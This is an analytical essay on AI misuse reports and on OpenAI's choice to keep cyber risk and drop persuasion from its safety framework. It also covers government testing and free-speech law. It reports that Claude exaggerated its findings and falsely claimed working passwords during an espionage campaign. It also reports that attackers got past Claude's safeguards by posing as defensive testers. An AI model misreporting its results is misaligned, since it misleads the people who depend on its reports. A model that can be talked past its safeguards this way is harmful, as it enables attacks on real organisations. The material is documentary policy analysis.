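There are many recent examples of scammers using AI. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes romance scams and fake legal services that relied on ChatGPT. The article is based on OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which also covers several covert influence operations. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) includes a likely "task scam" from Cambodia, in which victims do small online jobs and then have to pay to collect their supposed earnings. Anthropic has reported a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users.

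Identifiable criminals were evidently not enough to keep a risk in OpenAI's framework, since scams involve them too. OpenAI left scams to its usage rules and investigators, and kept social engineering only as a step in longer autonomous operations. If it had kept cyber mainly because cyber involves identifiable criminals and victims, it would have had the same reason to keep the part of persuasion that covers scams.

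The concentration of the damage probably mattered more. Scammers usually take money from one person at a time, so causing hundreds of billions of dollars in losses would take an enormous number of separate crimes. A hacker can expose many victims with one break-in. In another case in Anthropic's report, an attacker who used Claude to help break into a software vendor obtained data from thousands of the vendor's customers. Fraud also leaves more chances to intervene, since a bank can sometimes block a payment even after the scammer has convinced the victim.

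Models weaken the first of these differences because one scammer could use them to hold thousands of convincing conversations at once, as OpenAI feared in 2023. Fraud is perhaps the harm from the old persuasion category that most belongs in the framework, since its losses count directly towards OpenAI's financial threshold for severe harm.

### Hacking cases from 2025 and 2026

The hacking that OpenAI disclosed in mid-2025 was fairly modest. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer who used ChatGPT to improve ScopeCreep, malware disguised as a video-game tool. The developer opened a new account for each small improvement and then abandoned the account. There was no evidence that the malware had spread widely. Two hacking groups linked to China, APT5 and APT15, used ChatGPT for research,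 troubleshooting and routine software work.

Anthropic's cases from later that year were more serious. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), its August report, disclosed the extortion spree it calls GTG-2002, in which one attacker used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The attacker demanded sums ranging from about $75,000 to more than $500,000. The report also describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware.

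Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes suspicious activity that the company noticed in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the group targeted about 30 organizations worldwide, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm running defensive tests. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work by itself. The group broke into only a small number of the targets.

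Outside specialists doubted parts of this account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the network addresses and file signatures that other defenders could use to look for the same attacker. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group questioned whether attackers could get so much more out of these models than other people do. Anthropic had conceded that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

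The 80% to 90% figure measures the model's share of the work, not uplift. Hackers automated much of their scanning long before language models, so a model that does nine-tenths of the work may be replacing an older program that did eight-tenths.

The September 2026 report answers some of the criticism. Anthropic included indicators of compromise for several of the hacking groups, and the cases give a better idea of the damage:

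- A Russian espionage actor, whom Anthropic's evidence connects to the well-known group Midnight Blizzard, stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.
- ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.
- A lone French-speaking hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 political parties, media outlets and related targets. From one campaign platform he or she took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.
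- A Chinese-speaking group with two undergraduates among its members ran an automated search for flaws in network equipment, which produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month.

CyberScoop summarized the report as showing that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. Anthropic reached a similar view after studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the riskiest users now stood out for how well they orchestrated AI tools rather than their technical skill.

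Anthropic's evidence calls for caution because the company says it selected its most notable cases, and it estimated uplift by judging speed, scale and depth, without a control group. Midnight Blizzard was also breaking into governments long before it could use Claude. Anthropic agrees with sceptics that these attacks relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software, but argues that AI has changed the economics of such attacks.

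A stolen database is a loss even if Anthropic has overestimated the model's share in the theft. The losses in these cases are mainly data and fall far short of severe harm, but the cases show that people already use models to carry out real attacks on victims who can say what they lost.

### The reach of influence operations

Developers have documented influence operations at least as thoroughly. The September 2026 report covers nine. Anthropic and OpenAI both use the six-category Breakout Scale to compare the operations' impact. A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. A Category Three operation runs on several platforms and shows some signs of reaching real audiences, and a Category Five operation draws in prominent people such as politicians.

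OpenAI published its first report on influence operations in May 2024, and Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) gives the ratings. OpenAI (2025) followed up on Stop News, a Russian operation it had first described the year before. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed the International Burke Institute, a supposed Israeli think tank. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports its audience figures. OpenAI described the two newest operations in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, and Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* gives their ratings.

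| Operation | Disclosed | Measured reach | Category | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | May 2024 | Little impact | None above 2 | Dark Reading |
| Stop News (Russia) | October 2024, updated 2025 | 172 followers on its main X account; about 5,100 views per YouTube video | 3 at first | OpenAI |
| Burke Institute (Russia) | August 2026 | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 | Tom's Hardware |
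| LKM Company's news sites (France) | September 2026 | Little engagement with most articles | 2 | Anthropic |
| Radio Lengo Songo (Central African Republic) | September 2026 | Daily FM broadcasts, repeated by local outlets | 4 | Anthropic |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | October 2026 | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 for articles, 2 for comments | Qazinform |
| Dark Clark (Russia) | October 2026 | Public comment by politicians | 5 | Qazinform |

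Most operations reached few real people. Of the nine in Anthropic's report, one was in Category Four, three were in Category Three and four were lower. The ninth, a set of Russian state-media desks, had no rating. OpenAI found that posts by one Chinese-origin operation often drew replies only from the operation's own accounts. During the 2024 elections, none of the networks that OpenAI disrupted went viral or built a lasting audience. The deceptive activity with the widest social media reach in OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) was a hoax about the use of AI that had not involved AI.

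Dark Clark is the main exception. Its Russian operators told their superiors that they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported on one of the events. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the story then reached the Polish press and prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest barring entry to people who profess support for Bandera.

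The operation also ran a fake think tank in Latin America. Its local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* notes that the operation was the first in Category Five that OpenAI had disrupted.

However, ChatGPT contributed little to this success. The operators mostly used it to write progress reports for their bosses, and AI-generated fakes made up a minority of the work. Some of the reports were dishonest, because the operators asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for even if they had played no part in them. The operation was a fairly traditional deception, and a more persuasive model would not obviously have helped it reach more people.

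Anthropic found that influence operations had the widest genuine reach when state media distributed their material on radio and television. OpenAI found that planting stories in established outlets worked better than posting from fake accounts. The operators could already produce text easily, but they lacked an audience that trusted them. In hacking, by contrast, skilled labour was scarce, and models now supply it. This difference seems more important than the amount of damage so far, because it suggests that better models will increase the harm from hacking faster than the harm from influence operations.

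Low ratings are weaker evidence of safety than they may seem. Anthropic often catches an operation while its operators are still preparing it, and it cannot see what happens to the material after it leaves Claude. Extortion victims usually find out because the criminal must demand payment, but people whose opinions someone has secretly changed may never know. The most successful influence operations could therefore be missing from the record.

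The Breakout Scale also measures how far a message travels, not how it affects the people who receive it. One operation in the September report shows why this is a problem. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators cloned a real activist's Telegram account, had Claude study about 8,400 of his posts, and used Claude to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

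This is closer than fake news sites are to the private, individual persuasion that worried critics of OpenAI's decision. The operation got a Category Two rating, but that scale is based on platforms and audiences, so the rating would not reflect a private conversation that changed somebody's mind. No one has published a measurement of whether these conversations changed anyone's mind.

### The order of events

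These cases cannot be the reason OpenAI listed cyber in its beta framework in December 2023. The company began its public threat reporting two months later, in February 2024, according to the October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

Attacks carried out without AI better explain the original listing. In 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across England, and NotPetya, a Russian attack that spread far beyond its targets in Ukraine, caused losses usually put at about $10 billion. That is well short of hundreds of billions of dollars, but NotPetya showed that one piece of malware could damage companies all over the world within days.

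Propaganda has a deadly history too. In 1994, the Rwandan station RTLM urged its listeners to kill Tutsi during a genocide in which hundreds of thousands of people died. Scholars still disagree about how many of those deaths the broadcasts caused, but NotPetya clearly wiped the computers it infected. The historical record could therefore justify including both persuasion and cyber in the first framework, although the causal link is clearer for cyber.

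The timing also fits poorly with the idea that damage explains why OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. Six months earlier, OpenAI had reported seeing no evidence that its models were giving attackers meaningful breakthroughs in either creating new malware or building viral audiences. The extortion spree, GTG-1002 and the thefts of 2026 all came after that removal. Unless OpenAI had much stronger unpublished evidence, it kept cyber because of what it expected models to do.

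The later hacking cases matched OpenAI's expectations and gave it good reason to keep the category. The influence operations gave it much less reason to restore persuasion, since most had small audiences and the model contributed little to Dark Clark. But OpenAI dropped its persuasion threshold before it had this evidence, so the operations' weak results in 2025 and 2026 cannot have been the reason.

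## National-security backing

When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it kept cyber because of what it expected future models to do. Security agencies can shape such expectations because they know who attacks hospitals and power grids and how. They can also test models and tell developers which dangers to look for. Cyber had this kind of support in both the US and the UK at the time. Persuasion had much less, and in the same months the US government was closing offices that worked on foreign propaganda.

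### What a government can add

A developer testing whether its model could help someone shut down a power grid can build a practice network, but it probably doesn't know which real control systems are exposed, or which hostile groups have tried to break in and where they got stuck. An intelligence agency may know both, and it can advise the developer on what to test for, lend it testers, or run its own tests using secrets the developer isn't allowed to see.

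A government can also name the danger in a law or an official order. A developer then needs little further justification for listing the same danger, but has to explain any decision to drop it.

Such help makes OpenAI's 2025 criteria easier to meet. An agency that knows about attackers can supply the causal pathway that OpenAI requires for a plausible risk, and outside testers make a capability easier to measure. Nuclear risk is the clearest case, because OpenAI could not fully study it without classified information. OpenAI promised to work with national security officials on how to assess this risk, and it planned to strengthen its safeguards "in consultation with appropriate US government actors" if a model turned out to be dangerous in this area. In its paragraph on persuasion, OpenAI named partners only for labelling AI-generated media and mentioned no agency that could help it assess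 how persuasive a model was.

This may be part of why nuclear risk became a Research Category and persuasion did not, though the greater severity of nuclear risk could explain that just as well.

### The risks Washington named in 2023

The law firm Hogan Lovells' *White House announces AI companies' voluntary commitments to address AI-related risks* names the seven companies that made promises to the US government on 21 July 2023. OpenAI was one of them, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft. The text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies agreed to have people inside and outside the company attack their most powerful new models in search of flaws, and to give significant attention to five areas:

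- "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks";
- "Cyber capabilities", such as helping to find and exploit vulnerabilities;
- "system interaction and tool use", including the control of physical systems;
- the capacity of models to "self-replicate";
- "Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination".

Persuasion is not on the list. Companies could have counted it as a societal risk, since bias and discrimination were only examples of such risks, but they did not have to. The companies also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, but not text.

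President Biden signed a broader order on 30 October, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or use CBRN weapons, enabling "powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". In CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, described all three as potential national security risks.

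The definition in Biden's order also leaves out persuasion. The order mentions disinformation only in its opening section, as a "societal harm" alongside fraud, discrimination and bias. The definition includes deception only where a model uses it to escape control. OpenAI made much the same distinction in 2025, when it kept deception in its framework under Undermining Safeguards but removed persuasion of the public.

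The risks that the two documents named can be compared with the status OpenAI gave each of them in April 2025.

| Risk | July 2023 commitments | October 2023 definition | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber | Named | Named | Tracked Category |
| Biological and chemical | Named | Named | Tracked Category |
| Radiological | Named | Named | Research Category |
| Nuclear | Not named | Named | Research Category |
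| Self-replication | Named | Not named | Research Category |
| Evading control through deception | Not named | Named | Research Category |
| AI self-improvement | Not named | Not named | Tracked Category |
| Persuasion | Not named | Not named | Neither |

OpenAI kept every risk in the table that the U.S. government had named, and dropped persuasion, which the government had not named. AI self-improvement is an exception to this pattern, because OpenAI made it a Tracked Category although neither document had mentioned it. A risk could therefore enter the framework without official backing if OpenAI considered it important enough.

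The match is also weak evidence that OpenAI was following Washington. Officials and companies could have chosen weapons and hacking independently, because both can obviously do great damage. And OpenAI listed persuasion in December 2023, after both documents had appeared without it, so the lack of federal backing did not stop OpenAI then. That lack could explain the removal only if, by 2025, OpenAI had come to care more about government priorities or persuasion had become a more awkward subject.

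Official support for including cyber had also weakened by then. According to a note in the U.S. Code, President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, so its definition naming cyber had no force when OpenAI revised its framework. The July commitments were nominally still in place, since the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered much the same issues. But they were voluntary, and OpenAI evidently did not need a federal order to keep testing its models for hacking.

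### New remits in London and Washington

The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks the new name was meant to reflect: the development of "chemical and biological weapons", the use of AI "to carry out cyber-attacks", and "crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse". Kyle (2025) repeated the list ten days later in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee.

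The UK government did not name persuasion among the risks its AI Security Institute would focus on, although it did name fraud, which depends on persuasion. It added that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* (McKeon, 2025) reported this as a change of direction, but Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start.

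In its announcement, the UK government said the institute would draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, the country's technical authority on cyber security, and work with a laboratory for AI security research and the defence ministry's science organisation. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. No comparable body was to contribute expertise on propaganda or public opinion.

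The US followed on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the Department of Commerce told CAISI to lead unclassified tests of AI capabilities that might threaten national security and to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies on how to run such tests. The House Science Committee (2026) gave the same three examples in a paper the following January.

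Persuasion is not one of the examples, but CAISI was also to assess a related risk, "malign foreign influence arising from use of adversaries' AI systems". That would cover a Chinese chatbot whose answers contain hidden propaganda, but not obviously an American model that a Russian agency uses to win over voters, which is much closer to what OpenAI's old persuasion category was about. Lutnick was also hostile to anything resembling control of speech, and complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed for too long in the name of national security.

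CAISI got this remit seven weeks after OpenAI removed persuasion, so the remit can't have caused the removal, but it may show what the administration already thought in April. The word "demonstrable" also suggests that officials and OpenAI both preferred to focus on risks that a test can reveal. If so, neither needed to copy the other.

### The closure of US counter-disinformation offices

Before 2025, the US government had specialists in foreign propaganda, the best known of whom worked at the State Department's Global Engagement Center. KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation* reports that the centre shut in December 2024, while Biden was still president, because Congress had not extended its mandate. The department reorganised it as the lower-profile Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference office (R/FIMI).

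On 5 February 2025, ten weeks before OpenAI's change, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in one sentence of the Department of Justice's *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025). She said this would free resources for "more pressing priorities" and end the risk of "further weaponization" and abuse of prosecutors' discretion. She also limited criminal charges under foreign-agent laws to conduct resembling traditional espionage. According to NBC Connecticut, US intelligence agencies had warned for years that foreign influence operations were a growing danger.

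The State Department closed R/FIMI next. The Independent's *Trump admin closes State Department office battling foreign disinformation* reports that the department dismissed about 80 of the office's contractors in March and cut nearly all its contracts. On 16 April, the day after OpenAI published its new framework, the department put the remaining 40 staff on leave. Secretary of State Marco Rubio presented the closure as a defence of free speech. In *To Protect Free Speech, The Censorship-Industrial Complex Must Be Dismantled*, Rubio (2025) declared the Global Engagement Center dead under any name. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican chairman also praised the closure in *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025). According to KSL, Democrats objected that the US was leaving the field to Russia and China.

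These dates are close together, but that does not show that the closures caused OpenAI's decision. OpenAI published its framework before Rubio announced the end of R/FIMI, so it could only have been reacting to the March cuts or to a general expectation of closures. Bondi's memo came early enough to have influenced OpenAI, but the timing does not show that it did. OpenAI must also have spent some time drafting a framework with new criteria, new categories and revised thresholds, and it has not said when it decided to drop persuasion.

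The closures would have affected OpenAI's framework most directly by removing a source of knowledge. Officials who followed Russian or Iranian campaigns could have helped write a threat model for persuasion, as cyber agencies can for hacking. But these offices dealt with foreign campaigns, and none of their published tasks involved measuring how persuasive a new model was, so closing them did not take away a test OpenAI had relied on.

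OpenAI kept publishing reports that exposed covert influence operations from Russia, China and Iran in 2025 and 2026, which also counts against the idea that it was simply avoiding a subject the administration disliked. If it had been, it would probably have stopped publishing those reports first. However, foreign propagandists have few defenders in Washington, whereas a persuasion threshold could have restricted what a model did for ordinary American users.

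### What OpenAI's wording supports

OpenAI says in the framework that its risk assessment incorporates "relevant legal and policy mandates" and, where appropriate, feedback from "the U.S. government and its partners".

This shows that federal officials had a way to influence the list and that OpenAI regarded government policy as a legitimate consideration, but not that anyone in government commented on persuasion or that OpenAI gave such comments any weight. The sentence applies to every capability, and none of the five criteria that follow concerns whether a government considers a risk important.

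OpenAI's published explanation contains no direct evidence of government influence, such as a request from an official or an account by someone at OpenAI of how a new policy changed the decision. Its paragraph on persuasion does not mention the federal government, and the only outside document OpenAI credits for the criteria is a competitor's framework. When discussing nuclear risk, by contrast, OpenAI openly described its dependence on US officials. It may have had reasons to keep political advice private, but the explanation does not support the claim that it received any.

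OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 uses almost the same sentence, but adds "the European Commission and other government agencies" to the bodies whose feedback OpenAI considers and replaces "mandates" with "guidance and requirements". When OpenAI had to consider European rules, the same kind of assessment led it to include harmful manipulation in its list.

This is good evidence that legal mandates can put a risk on a developer's list. It is weaker evidence about why OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, because OpenAI wrote the later document to comply with the law. The United States also had no mandate on persuasion in 2025, so government policy could at most have made the category easy to remove.

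### State support for work on manipulation

Some skilled government researchers continued to test persuasion. Researchers at the UK institute helped to produce the largest experiments on political persuasion by chatbots, published in July 2025. Five months earlier, the government had said that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech, but the institute evidently took its new remit to include measuring whether a model can change people's minds. The main results came too late for OpenAI to use in April 2025.

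The EU's Code of Practice provided the legal definition that persuasion had lacked. This official recognition led OpenAI and Microsoft to list harmful manipulation as a risk, but neither set a threshold that would trigger consequences.

A determined developer can set a threshold without most of the support a government might offer through a legal definition and the means to test. Google DeepMind based its manipulation threshold on its own research, without anything like the help that security agencies give on hacking. OpenAI also did without most of this support when it wrote its persuasion levels in 2023.

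Government attention to a risk doesn't guarantee it a place in OpenAI's framework either. The UK government named fraud as a security concern two months before OpenAI published its revised framework, which still left fraud out. OpenAI also moved radiological threats to the less strict Research Category, although both American documents from 2023 had listed them.

### Joint testing in 2026

American support for cyber testing grew considerably in 2026. On 5 May, CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The agreements let government testers examine models before and after release. Developers often hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the models can do. Some of the work can take place in classified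 settings, and experts from several agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models.

OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI's predecessor since 2024 and renegotiated their agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the centre's core work, before and after it was renamed, as testing for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. NIST's announcement refers only to capabilities and risks related to national security, which could include some work on persuasion, but it doesn't mention any.

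President Trump went further on cyber four weeks later. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, sets up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then take part in a voluntary scheme:

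1. It asks the government whether a model it is developing is covered.
2. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. It works with the government to choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences.

The order creates no licensing requirement. Whether it covers a model depends only on the model's hacking ability, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains. An extremely persuasive model could fall outside the order, and so could one capable of helping to make a biological weapon. The omission of persuasion therefore does not show that officials considered it harmless.

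Trump also had a practical reason to single out cyber, because the same models can protect government systems. He told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, and to set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry to find and fix software flaws. Officials therefore want developers to measure hacking ability partly so the government can use it.

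This support came after the models had improved. Defense One (2026) attributes the administration's change of approach to Anthropic's Mythos and says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber increased the concern. Both models appeared about a year after OpenAI decided to keep cyber in its framework. The NSA's involvement can help explain why cyber is now well established in the framework, but not why OpenAI chose it over persuasion in 2025.

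Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported on 4 August that the White House had completed the voluntary scheme, a few weeks after AI agents broke into companies' systems. The following month, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the scheme was still unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether the final version covers anything beyond hacking.

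Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported on 25 September that the White House was also asking to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the British institute does, on the grounds that "they're American companies". If the developers agree, the institute, which has studied both hacking and persuasion, will have to wait for an American review that concentrates on hacking.

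## Free-speech objections

Marco Rubio's free-speech argument against the State Department's counter-propaganda office can also be made against safety frameworks. Holding back a model because it is too convincing restricts argument, much of it political, while holding back a hacking tool mostly restricts break-ins. This could explain why OpenAI kept cyber and removed persuasion, but OpenAI did not cite free speech as a reason in either its announcement of the revised framework or the framework's paragraph on persuasion.

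### The case against a persuasion limit

The argument starts from the First Amendment, which bars American governments from abridging the freedom of speech. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts as little speech as possible, and few laws pass this test. Political speech gets the strongest protection. In Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), a case about prescription drug marketing, the Supreme Court held that a state may not restrict speech because it finds the speech too persuasive.

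Most persuasion is also lawful, and much of it is useful. Charities ask for money, health departments urge people to get vaccinated, and shops advertise. Hackenburg and colleagues treated the extra donations that Claude won for Save the Children as a measure of persuasive power, but a fundraiser would call those donations a success.

A test of persuasive power can't distinguish health campaigns, advocacy and advertising from propaganda. A model that can persuade a hesitant parent to vaccinate a child could probably persuade another parent not to, and it might score about the same on both tasks. A limit on the score would therefore restrict these uses as well as covert influence operations.

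How much legitimate speech a limit on persuasion would restrict depends on what the developer has to do once a model reaches it. OpenAI's 2023 rule required a score of medium or lower before general release, which implied making the model less persuasive for everyone. Under the looser 2025 rule on safeguards, OpenAI could have tried to detect covert campaigns while leaving honest advocates alone. The free-speech objection was therefore a good one against the 2023 rule. The 2025 rule would have largely answered it, but OpenAI removed persuasion in the same document that introduced that rule.

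### Code as speech

The First Amendment can protect hacking tools too, because programmers use code to explain ideas to each other. US courts developed much of this law in 1990s encryption disputes, when the government required a licence to publish strong encryption programs online.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish such a program, won before three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. They ruled that his source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on publishing it. The court then sent the case to a larger panel for rehearing, according to a Belfer Center discussion of the encryption cases. The government relaxed its rules in 2000, and the larger panel never decided the case.

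In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. Peter Junger taught encryption in a computer law course and, according to the ACLU of Ohio's page *Junger v. Daley*, feared that the export rules might stop him from admitting foreign students or get him into legal trouble for posting his own programs. The judges accepted that national security can outweigh protected speech, but required the government to show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would actually reduce them. A law against persuasive models would be hard to defend under that standard, since nobody has yet shown that a more persuasive model leads to severe harm.

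The publisher of a hacker magazine lost *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), a case over a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit recognised that the First Amendment can protect code, but it upheld a ban on posting code that gives people unauthorised access to copyrighted works. A program both expresses something to its readers and does something when a computer runs it. The ban addressed only what the program did, so the court considered it content-neutral and applied a more lenient test than strict scrutiny.

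This reasoning applies much better to hacking than to persuasion. An exploit does its damage when a machine runs it, whether or not anyone understands it. A persuasive message works only if someone understands it, so a government can hardly regulate the effect without regulating the message. The distinction is less clear when a model explains a vulnerability in plain English, which is closer to writing a textbook than to supplying a tool.

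Calling persuasion conduct rather than speech is unlikely to overcome the free-speech objection. California made a similar argument in defense of a law meant to stop employers from punishing workers who skip meetings about politics or religion. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Keeps California’s “Captive Audience” Meeting Ban on Hold* reports that the court rejected the argument. The law applied only when an employer expressed an opinion on those subjects, so the judges required strict scrutiny.

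Congress has also made unauthorised access to computers a crime. Applying that law to AI agents raises new problems. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit indicated that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing", leaving open which person, as Mike Masnick explains on Techdirt's *9th circuit* page. But the basic offence is clear, whereas US law has no general offence of changing people's minds, only narrow ones such as fraud and incitement.

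### Election deepfake laws

California tested how far a state can restrict AI-generated political deception. In July 2024, the satirist Christopher Kohls posted a parody ad in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws against election deepfakes that September, and Kohls sued within minutes.

California's AB 2839 let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election media sue the person who posted it. Judge John Mendez of the Eastern District of California struck the law down in *Kohls v. Bonta* on 29 August 2025. He agreed that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, citing the robocalls in Joe Biden's voice that told people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. But he thought the law reached much too far, because it let almost anyone act as a censor, didn't require any actual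 injury, and penalised only fakes that might harm a candidate.

Mendez suggested narrower rules. California could have banned false statements about when and where to vote, for example, or allowed only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue. It could also have relied on existing defamation law and fact-checking. The state argued that it could act against falsehoods meant to manipulate voters, but Mendez answered that an intent to "deceive and manipulate" is not enough to remove constitutional protection.

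AB 2839 covered only fabricated or altered audio, images and video. A limit on persuasive power would also apply to models that persuade people with true statements. If California could not penalise convincing fakes in this way, a law against convincing, truthful political argument would be much harder to defend in court.

California's other law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to deal with deceptive election content. Mendez had struck it down earlier that month under Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He gave no opinion on the free-speech arguments against it (Colorado Politics, 2025). California appealed in September 2025. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute keep a page on the case, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), which lists briefs up to March 2026 and still classes the case as open. The appeal concerns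 AB 2655, so it appears to leave the free-speech ruling on AB 2839 in place.

A federal judge in Hawaii, Shanlyn Park, ruled similarly on 30 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says* reports that she found the state's law regulated speech based on its subject and punished a mere "risk of harming" a candidate. Fox News' *Babylon Bee touts legal win over Hawaii government's 'war against political memes'* quotes her as saying political speech is "at the core" of what the First Amendment protects.

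Minnesota's law against election deepfakes remains in force. MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit refused in February to suspend it while Kohls and a state legislator challenge it. X Corp., which owns the social network X, also lost an early ruling in its challenge to the law. Bloomberg Law reports that X failed to show it faced enforcement and so had no standing to raise Section 230. Neither ruling settled whether the law violates the First Amendment.

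Courts may be more willing to let a state act against a specific injury. In September 2026 a federal judge let Minnesota enforce a separate law against apps that make fake nude images of people while xAI's challenge continues. He cited the financial and psychological harm to the people in the images and xAI's delay in suing, but called the constitutional issues "complex" (MPR News, 2026). Victims of fake nude images are usually easier to identify than victims of a persuasive political argument.

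### Chatbot output

The courts have not decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. The best-known case is Garcia v. Character Technologies, in which Megan Garcia blamed the company's chatbot for her teenage son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. On 21 May 2025, five weeks after OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework, Judge Anne Conway let the case proceed and said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage".

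However, her order allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive what the chatbot wrote, according to Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death*, which reprints an Associated Press report. A government that limited a model's persuasiveness might therefore have to justify restricting what readers can receive, even if the model has no rights of its own.

No higher court reviewed her reasoning, because the parties settled. Legal Newsline reports that by 13 January 2026 the families' lawyers had settled all their claims against the company, its founders and Google. A commentary from AEI, a think tank, still describes protection for chatbot speech as possibly the ultimate issue in such suits.

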